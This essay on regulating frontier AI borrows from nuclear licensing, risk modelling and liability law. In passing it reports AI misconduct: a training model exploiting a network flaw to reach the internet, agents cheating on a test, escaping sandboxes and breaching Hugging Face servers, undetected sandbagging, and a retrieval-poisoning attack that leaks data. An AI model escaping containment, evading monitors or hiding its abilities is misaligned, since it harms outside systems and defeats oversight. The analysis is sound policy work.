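- *Training the model to behave well.* Developers should clean up their training tasks and penalise models that cheat. The programs that grade a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the people who monitor it.
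- *Containment.* Developers should attack their own isolated computers with partly trained versions of the model, fix the weaknesses they find, and store records where the model can't alter them.
- *Monitoring.* A live system should detect dangerous actions, alert a person and pause the run automatically.

With an automatic pause, staff would not have to decide whether suspicious activity requires stopping a test. That decision went wrong in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that it did not. But the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment.

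The proposal was partly a response to a containment failure. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in a network setting to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. By November, OpenAI had built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for release. The model may gain a dangerous ability during training, which would invalidate an inability argument that was sound at the start. The developer would have to repeat its tests on partly trained versions and show that its containment could hold a model more capable than the last version it tested.

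OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public. OpenAI also says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

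### A single scale for every developer

On 30 November OpenAI proposed successive capability thresholds for the whole industry, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if better training raises that probability to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

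Perplexity is less directly related to harm than OpenAI's existing levels, although a regulator would find it convenient to use one number for every model. A low perplexity shows that a model predicts text well, but not whether it can make a pathogen or break into a bank. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

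The proposed condition for passing the first threshold relates more closely to safety. Developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Astra's results suggest that this could be hard to meet, since Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor but its behaviour was harder to monitor.

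OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce these limits or what role governments would play. In September it had asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including independent assessment and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its separate proposal for international standards would not automatically require a licence or approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

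### Capability as an input to risk

Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is only an input to an estimate of risk, and their objection applies to all these thresholds. For example, Astra would get the same score whether OpenAI gave a few vetted testers access to its full cyber abilities or let anyone download the model, but the second would be far more dangerous.

They make a similar point about safety cases, which aim neither to estimate how likely or severe the harm is nor to cover every scenario that leads to it. A developer could write a careful argument about two ways of causing harm and overlook a third.

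One practical argument for licensing by capability is that a developer can test capability before release, whereas nobody can measure the harm until it happens. An authority that waited for reliable data on losses might have to wait for a disaster. Testing also fits how developers already work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies usually call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards are insufficient.

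This is a good argument for testing, but it relies too heavily on the tests being dependable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's evaluations had not caught these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests. Tests can also miss deliberate underperformance. When testers told Astra to underperform, it did so undetected. This was an artificial exercise, and OpenAI did not report that Astra had hidden its abilities without being told to. But an inability argument depends on the model trying its best, and the exercise shows that the company might not notice if it didn't.

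These weaknesses matter most when a model appears safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser, it has that ability, whatever else the tests missed. If it fails, the cause could be lack of ability, poor testing or deliberate underperformance. An authority can therefore demand stronger safeguards when tests find a dangerous ability, but it should be more cautious about approving a model on the grounds that they found none.

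Touzet and colleagues' objection is strongest when the authority has to decide whether those safeguards are sufficient. Astra's test results justify stricter protection than GPT-5.6 Sol needed, but they can't show whether it is acceptable for 8.5% of attempts to get past the model's refusals. That depends on who makes the attempts, which ones other safeguards stop, and how much damage the rest could do.

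## Estimating AI harm scenario by scenario

A *risk model* is a set of scenarios that lead from hazard to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. Capability tests don't provide these estimates. Nuclear engineers have built risk models since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun to build them for AI.

### The three levels of a nuclear risk assessment

Engineers call the nuclear version *probabilistic risk assessment*. It uses the same three levels as the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and each starts from the results of the one before:

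1. Level 1 estimates how often an accident would damage the core. The analyst starts with an event such as a power cut and follows a branching diagram in which each safety system either works or fails.
2. Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material would then escape from the containment, and in what amounts.
3. Level 3 estimates where the material would go and how many people it would harm.

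Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reactor has one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage. The containment fails early in one such accident in 20, and a person living nearby then has one chance in 100 of receiving a quickly fatal dose. That person's risk is

1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 1 in 20 million per year.

In a 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC set goals for how low such a risk should be. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to fatal cancers. Americans had about five chances in 10,000 of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal comes to about five in 10 million. The plant in the example poses a tenth of that risk.

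These goals guide the NRC's rules as a whole, and an individual plant does not have to meet them to get a licence. They cover only deaths, so a plant could meet both even if an accident there would force thousands of people from their homes. They also leave out sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. Many AI scenarios likewise begin with somebody who intends harm.

Five reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. That is a higher rate than many nuclear risk assessments would suggest, although these reactors differed greatly in design. AI developers do not yet have even this much experience to check their estimates against.

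### What the levels would be for AI

| Level | Reactor | AI model | Main evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident damages the core | Model gives dangerous help, or an agent exceeds its instructions | Tests and the developer's records |
| 2 | Material escapes the containment | The help or the agent gets past monitoring, account bans or isolated computers | Attacks on the developer's own safeguards, and near misses |
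| 3 | Radiation harms people off site | Somebody completes an attack, or an agent damages outside systems | Crime statistics, incident reports and expert judgement |

The Hugging Face break-in fits this scheme fairly well. The agents looked for ways to cheat on their test, got out of their sandboxes, and then entered another company's servers. A developer can study the first two levels on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights, Level 2 provides almost no protection.

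The scheme is weak because AI has no equivalent of core damage. Nearly all severe reactor accidents pass through that one physical state, so an analyst can sort thousands of possible accidents into a few kinds of release. A stolen design, a rigged election and an engineered pathogen have no such state in common. An analyst of AI harm therefore has to model each scenario separately and will leave some out.

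### A price for ransomware

SaferAI, a research organisation, has published one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into factors that somebody can estimate.
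3. Estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how useful a model would be to an attacker.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers, including their uncertainty.

The factors go into a formula:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

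Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by leading states. One scenario involves criminal groups of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimate is

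10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

To get the 6.4%, the study divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. It then multiplies the chances of success at each step, since the attacker must succeed at all of them. The study puts the chance of moving through the firm's network at 65%, collecting its data at 90%, controlling the malicious software from outside at 90%, and completing the encryption at 80%. Those four multiply to about 42%, so the other steps, including the original break-in, must have a combined chance of about 15%.

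Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the $0.8 million in damage per attack. The rest is ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Estimates of the share who pay vary, and one industry survey suggests it is at least 56%, but using 56% would raise the damage per attack by less than a fifth.

The study also checks its estimate against reported ransom payments. The estimated ransoms would bring in about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people thought to carry out such attacks brought in as much, ransoms would total about $600 million, compared with $813 million reported worldwide for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and the comparison provides little evidence about the cost of recovery.

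### How much AI adds

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, low and high figures, and a degree of confidence. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer drew a random value for each factor from each expert's ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times to produce a range for the total harm.

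The levels of ability came from two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks. For example, an expert would estimate how often a criminal would get into a firm's network using a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

Repeating this for nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates. The researchers instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. They could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario, where the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two methods' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

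The study found that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason is that the language model predicted AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The 2025 espionage campaign gives reason to doubt this prediction, since Claude did most of the hands-on work despite its mistakes. Another reason is that the model often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

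All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, which is like starting a nuclear consequence analysis after the containment has failed. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. A licensing authority would need that factor because it reflects the developer's safeguards most directly. The models also leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

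The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and deciding where defenders should concentrate.

### How small errors multiply

The following figures are invented. Without an AI model, criminals make 100 attempts a year at some kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million:

100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year.

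With the model, more criminals try and more of them succeed:

300 × 0.04 × $50 million = $600 million a year.

The model adds $500 million a year. Suppose each of the three factors in the second line could be three times too high or three times too low. If all three are too high, the true figure is $600 million ÷ 27, or about $22 million. If all three are too low, it is $600 million × 27, or about $16 billion, which is 729 times as much.

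Three errors are unlikely to all be that large and in the same direction. If they are independent, and each stays within a factor of three nine times in ten, the total will usually stay within a factor of about 6.7, or between about $90 million and $4 billion. This assumes that each factor is as likely to be a given multiple too high as too low, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average is nearly $1.2 billion, twice the central estimate, because the range extends much further above $600 million than below it. The estimates from SaferAI's human experts were similarly skewed, with an average higher than the middle half of the estimates.

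Comparisons are less sensitive to these errors. If an attack costs $100 million instead of $50 million, both totals double, and the model still multiplies the harm by six. A regulator could therefore be more confident in ranking two models, or two sets of safeguards, than in deciding whether either keeps losses below $1 billion.

Such a range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss. If losses are heavy-tailed, it is a poor guide to the chance that next year's loss will exceed $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a stated loss. They suggest modelling the extremes separately.

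### A broader survey with coarser estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover more kinds of harm in less detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their adaptation of the nuclear method works as follows:

1. The assessor goes through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect.
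2. For each item, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same.
3. The assessor writes out the chain from the system to the harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm.
4. The assessor places the harm in one of six bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood in a band of odds.
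5. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card and keeps a record of the evidence and assumptions.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant reads outside documents into its store of reference material. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later consults the document while answering an ordinary question and sends confidential data to the attacker. SaferAI's nine scenarios would not cover this attack, because in them criminals use AI as a tool rather than attacking the AI itself. The method also makes assessors consider harm from a system that does its task badly, not only from one that does a dangerous task well.

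Using the bands avoids implying that anyone knows the likelihood of an unprecedented event to the nearest percentage point, but it can hide large changes. If a band runs from $100 million to $1 billion, the sixfold increase in the invented example would leave the model in the same band.

When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This is a sensible precaution for a single step, but overestimates multiply across a chain of steps. If the estimate at each of three steps is twice what it should be, the final figure is eight times too high.

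Wisakanto and colleagues have mainly published a tool. Their spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing, and they give no results from an expert panel to compare with SaferAI's.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

Researchers can sometimes measure how much a model helps instead of asking experts. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how the two groups do. The ratio of the groups' success rates is one measure of uplift.

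In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other relied on the internet.

The primary outcome was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of participants did with AI (about four people) and 6.6% did without it (about five). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

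In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models gave no help with the whole workflow, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the completion rate only about a quarter of the time. Small gains on single tasks could also compound. If AI made each of two independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a person would be about twice as likely to complete both.

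The result cannot show how much later models would help. It is also not direct evidence about skilled actors, who might gain less because they already know the techniques, or more because they can tell which answers are right and use them. The participants also did not attempt to obtain materials or release the pathogen, as an attacker would have to.

A risk model can connect a result like this to harm. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts from a hypothetical finding, such as AI enabling an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead then estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The trial supplies one factor in that calculation, but the number of people who would attempt such an attack still comes from judgement.

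### The European duty to model risk

The European Union already asks some developers to do this kind of analysis. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company that signs the chapter must:

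- develop scenarios and model the risk using methods that are at least state of the art;
- estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm;
- decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, allowing a margin for error;
- go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Under the code, a signatory can describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a number. Its acceptance criteria must include levels of capability but need not include levels of estimated risk. A signatory could therefore estimate the risk as required and still base its decision mainly on capability.

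"State of the art" is also an uncertain standard in a field this young. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and think some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods of risk management. The European Commission can question a company's method but has few well-tested examples to compare it with.

### Setting a limit on risk itself

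A *risk threshold* sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Such a rule limits the risk of harm, which is what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold limits only one cause of that risk.

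The Federal Aviation Administration sets an explicit threshold for aircraft safety. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues translate as one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They want AI rules to allow similarly concrete claims, such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain test score would cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year.

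Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung are more cautious because they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide most cases. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

The invented example shows how this could work. Suppose an authority lets a model add no more than $300 million a year to the original $100 million in losses. If criminals would make 300 attempts at $50 million each, their success rate must stay below

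$400 million ÷ (300 × $50 million) ≈ 2.7%.

Experts would then judge which test score corresponds to a success rate of 2.7%, and that score would become the capability threshold. The uncertainty would remain, but the authority would have explained why it chose that score and could revise it when the evidence changed.

Someone also has to choose the limit of $300 million. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A goal like the NRC's, set at 0.1% of an existing risk, would allow a few hundred million dollars of added harm. But if ten developers each caused that much harm, the total could reach several billion. The authority would have to divide a limit among companies or accept that the total will grow with the number of models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, since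 the public bears the risk.

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. No one can yet give such guarantees for AI systems whose inner workings even their developers do not fully understand, so an AI authority would have to rely more on the estimates than a nuclear regulator does.

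### False precision, missing data and adaptive attackers

A figure such as $102 million looks more certain than it is, and people may repeat it without its range. Murray and colleagues reply that verbal estimates are worse, because nobody can disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If an analyst predicts a tenfold increase and losses hardly change, others can go back through the factors and look for the mistake.

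This is a good defence of publishing estimates, but it does not justify relying on them to approve a model. Experts can be wrong about their own uncertainty as well as about the risk. In SaferAI's study, some experts consistently gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the rest of the group, as one would expect, but others hardly ever did. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

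The lack of data is harder to overcome. Criminals do not report their failed attacks, and firms often conceal successful ones. SaferAI also had no suitable test of a model's ability to deceive people, so it used scores on hacking tasks even for scenarios that begin with a fraudulent email. For biological attacks, the absence of recent cases puts a rough upper limit on the rate. Thirty years without an event would suggest, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 10% a year. That limit holds only if conditions stay the same, and new AI models change them.

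*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC's use of expert judgement where data are scarce as a precedent for using it in AI risk estimates. It predicts that these estimates will depend less on experts as tests and uplift studies improve. The precedent is only partly convincing, because nuclear experts fill gaps in a risk model that also contains measured failure rates for pumps and valves, while the SaferAI estimates rely mostly on judgement for how much risk an AI model adds. An authority could improve the evidence by making incident reports and uplift trials conditions of a licence.

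The third objection is that attackers adapt to new defences, whereas a pump does not change its behaviour when an engineer installs a better valve. The criminal group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. A model of its old method would include a step that the group no longer needs. Defenders adapt too, and if they halved the success rate in the invented example to 2%, the yearly harm would fall from $600 million to $300 million, unless the criminals found easier targets.

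Murray and colleagues accept that analysts will have to keep revising and replacing their models. Revision works better for common crimes, where new data arrive every month, than for a rare attack that might happen once. It also cannot identify scenarios that nobody has thought of, and the researchers say those would need a different approach.

For rare attacks, an authority could borrow the NRC's design-basis threat. The authority would describe an attacker with a specified level of skill, budget and equipment, and require the applicant to estimate what that attacker could do with and without the model. The applicant would not have to guess how many such people exist. The authority would still have to decide which attackers to include, and update the description as the tools available to attackers improved.

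## Limiting access, preparing the public and assigning liability

A siting rule still gives some protection when the estimate behind it is wrong. If a reactor releases more radioactive material than the analyst expected, the material must still cross land where few people live. An authority that distrusts its estimates of AI harm could seek similar protection by restricting who may use a model's dangerous abilities, helping the people and organisations most at risk to prepare, or settling in advance who pays for the damage.

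### One model for several groups of users

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group first and to larger groups later. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. Organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, got access first, on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them. Other Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive work but not to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw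 (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model itself still refuses the riskiest ones. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less often. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires legal statements from them. From September it also required individual users to have a physical security key.

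For some requests, nearly all the protection comes from deciding who gets access to Daybreak Red. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version in Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable to look for flaws in software, but its safeguards pass requests to write an exploit or to test a system's defences by attacking them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available only to vetted users. At first these were all American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US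 government to admit others. By late November Anthropic had released a newer pair, and security teams could apply for advanced cyber abilities on several of its models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The authorities can also withdraw access. Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026 after a US export control directive against the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Switching off a model is faster than any evacuation. But defenders lost the model along with everyone else, and the directive could not have recalled a file already copied.

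### A user group and a low population zone

The low population zone around a reactor limits the number of possible victims nearby. Restricting an AI model to approved users limits the number of people who could use it to cause harm, but their victims could be anywhere.

| | Low population zone | Restricted user group |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about people inside | They are few enough for officials to evacuate or otherwise protect | They are honest and keep others out of their accounts |
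| Assumption about people outside | Distance reduces their dose | They cannot get the same ability by deception, by theft or from another model |
| Effect if one person breaks the assumption | That person may receive a higher dose | That person may attack a large number of others |

Experience gives reasons to doubt both assumptions about users. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Those researchers had received the model's file. A leak of that kind is much harder with Astra, because testers use it through OpenAI's service. Anthropic reports that outsiders use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called *distillation*. The resulting model may have no safeguards.

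When a developer verifies a user, it does not learn which systems that user has permission to attack. A security consultant may have permission to attack one hospital's network as a test, but not the network of the hospital next door. The model cannot easily distinguish authorised targets from unauthorised ones, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot check. An authority could require users to register the systems they have permission to test, and require the developer to block attacks on any others.

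The size of the group also matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that each approved account has one chance in 10,000 per year of falling into the wrong hands or of belonging to someone who turns to crime. If the accounts are independent, the chance of at least one such case in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of accounts. That is about 10% for 1,000 accounts and more than 99% for 50,000. OpenAI has a good reason to let the group grow, since every hospital and water company it leaves out has to defend itself with weaker tools. In OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A wider programme protects more of the possible victims but also makes a bad user more likely.

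Restricting access mostly makes an attack less likely by reducing the number of people who could start one. It does little to limit the harm from the worst attack, because an approved user who turns out to be a criminal has the most capable version of the model. Monitoring can limit the damage somewhat by cutting such a user off early. Vetting users does not stop an agent from misbehaving by itself, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

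### Preparing for harm that gets through

Bernardi and colleagues start from the assumption that restrictions will weaken. They cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and note that another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost two years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. If dangerous abilities become cheap in the same way, a licensing authority would eventually have to supervise small firms and perhaps individuals. So they ask what society can do to reduce the harm while holding fixed which AI abilities exist and who has them. They call this *adaptation*, and divide it into three kinds of action along the path from use to harm:

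- *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or more costly. A company can hide its employees' contact details from people who write fraudulent emails, and a court can punish the senders.
- *Defence* makes harmful use less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to recognise the emails, and let only a few people open its most sensitive files.
- *Remedy* reduces the damage after an attack succeeds. A hospital can keep backup power, and a city can practise restarting its electricity grid.

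Some remedies work without any estimate of what the AI model could do. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records is better prepared for both an AI-assisted attack and a mistake like CrowdStrike's faulty update. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to suggest possible measures, and do not claim to show which work best.

**Early warning and patching.** A staged release can give defenders time to find flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Someone has to check and repair each one, so finding flaws faster helps only if the repairs keep up.

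Attackers can also use the announcement of a fix to locate the flaw. Anthropic found that its Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If half the remaining vulnerable computers install a fix every ten days, an attacker who takes 30 days to write an exploit can use it against one computer in eight, while an attacker who takes 31 minutes can use it against almost all of them. In the case of NotPetya, before attackers had such help, some firms had still not installed a fix after three months.

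**DNA synthesis screening.** Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. This comes closer than most measures to guarding an ingredient, and it works whichever AI model the buyer used. But people can avoid screening by ordering from companies that don't screen, or by making DNA in their own laboratory with a benchtop machine. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers also showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The team then worked with the software's suppliers on an update that caught most of the redesigned versions.

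**Incident reporting.** Bernardi and colleagues want governments to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, because AI's role in causing harm is often indirect and hard to see. Reports filed within New York's 72-hour deadline will help people learn from an incident but may come too late to stop it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. A report could still have protected the next company in the agents' path, if the office that received it had known whom to warn.

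### Who would hold the duties

Around a reactor, the law assigns these jobs to particular people. AI has no such division of labour.

| Duty | Around a reactor | Around an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the alarm | The operator must be able to notify state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency | The developer reports to a state office within days, and may not know whose systems are at risk |
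| Ordering protective action | State and local officials | The owner of each system, once the software's maker has issued a fix |
| Practising the response | The operator and officials, in regular exercises | Each organisation, if it chooses to or the rules of its own industry require it |
| Compensating victims | Reactor owners, through a shared insurance scheme | Whoever a court finds liable, if that party can pay |

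Nuclear duties are easier to assign because they depend on location. A county ten miles from a reactor knows it needs a plan, but location doesn't show who needs one for Astra. The closest equivalents to nearby counties are probably organisations that many others depend on, such as makers of widely used software, DNA suppliers and network operators. An AI licensing authority could reach most of them only through the developer, for example by requiring the developer to warn software makers a set number of days before release and to give them access to the model.

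Officials near a reactor have an emergency zone to plan for, but these organisations would not know how large an incident to prepare for. A city, for example, could not tell whether to plan for losing one hospital's computers or every hospital's at once. Preparedness addresses only part of what a consequence analysis covers, namely how much of an attack gets through and how quickly people recover.

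### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost

The Price-Anderson Act's cap on compensation dates from 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors that could bankrupt them. In return for the cap, the Act guarantees a fund for the victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the layers as they stood in July 2025:

1. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
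2. If the damage exceeds that, all reactor owners share the excess, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. That comes to about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that the claims may exceed both layers, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

The total before Congress acts is

$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

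Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. Title 10 of the *Code of Federal Regulations* limits the payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that this may delay compensation, and that the Act does not specify where the money for damages above the limit would come from. No accident has yet required the second layer. The largest set of claims followed the Three Mile Island accident, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

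The limit is the amount of insurance available to the industry, not an estimate of how much harm a reactor could do. Japan's compensation for Fukushima, about $63 billion, is nearly four times the American fund.

For some smaller reactors, the required insurance does reflect the possible harm, if only roughly. The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations is

insurance = $185 × power in kilowatts of heat × population factor.

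To find the population factor, the owner divides the population of each nearby community by the square of its distance in miles and adds up the results. A 100-megawatt reactor with no communities nearby has a factor of 1 and needs $18.5 million of insurance. If the only community nearby is a town of 50,000 people four miles away, the sum is 50,000 ÷ 4² = 3,125, which raises the factor to 1.4 and the insurance to $25.9 million. An AI authority could not copy this formula, because a model has no equivalent of a reactor's power or the population near it.

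A cap on payouts makes it possible to insure losses whose average is infinite. In the earlier Pareto example with a tail exponent of 1, an insurer that pays at most $16 billion per incident pays about $10.7 million on average, which it can cover with premiums. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above $16 billion, and the average of that excess is still infinite.

Under this kind of scheme, a regulator can enforce payment as well as organise it. If an owner lets its insurance lapse, the NRC may suspend or revoke its licence.

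### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants similar rules for developers of frontier models. They would apply to what he calls *Critical AI Occurrences*, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would have three features:

- It would be *strict*. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, although the developer could still object that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.
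- It would be *exclusive*. Victims would claim from the developer alone, which would reduce litigation and the total risk that insurers carry.
- It would be *limited*. A cap would keep premiums affordable, and Trout would set it well above what developers could pay from their own funds.

Developers would also have to buy insurance. Without it, a company has too little reason to prevent losses larger than its own worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the developer only $100 million, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $20 billion. The developer would therefore not buy it. An insurer liable for the full $100 billion could lower the developer's premium by $500 million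 a year if it installed the safeguard, which would make the safeguard worth buying.

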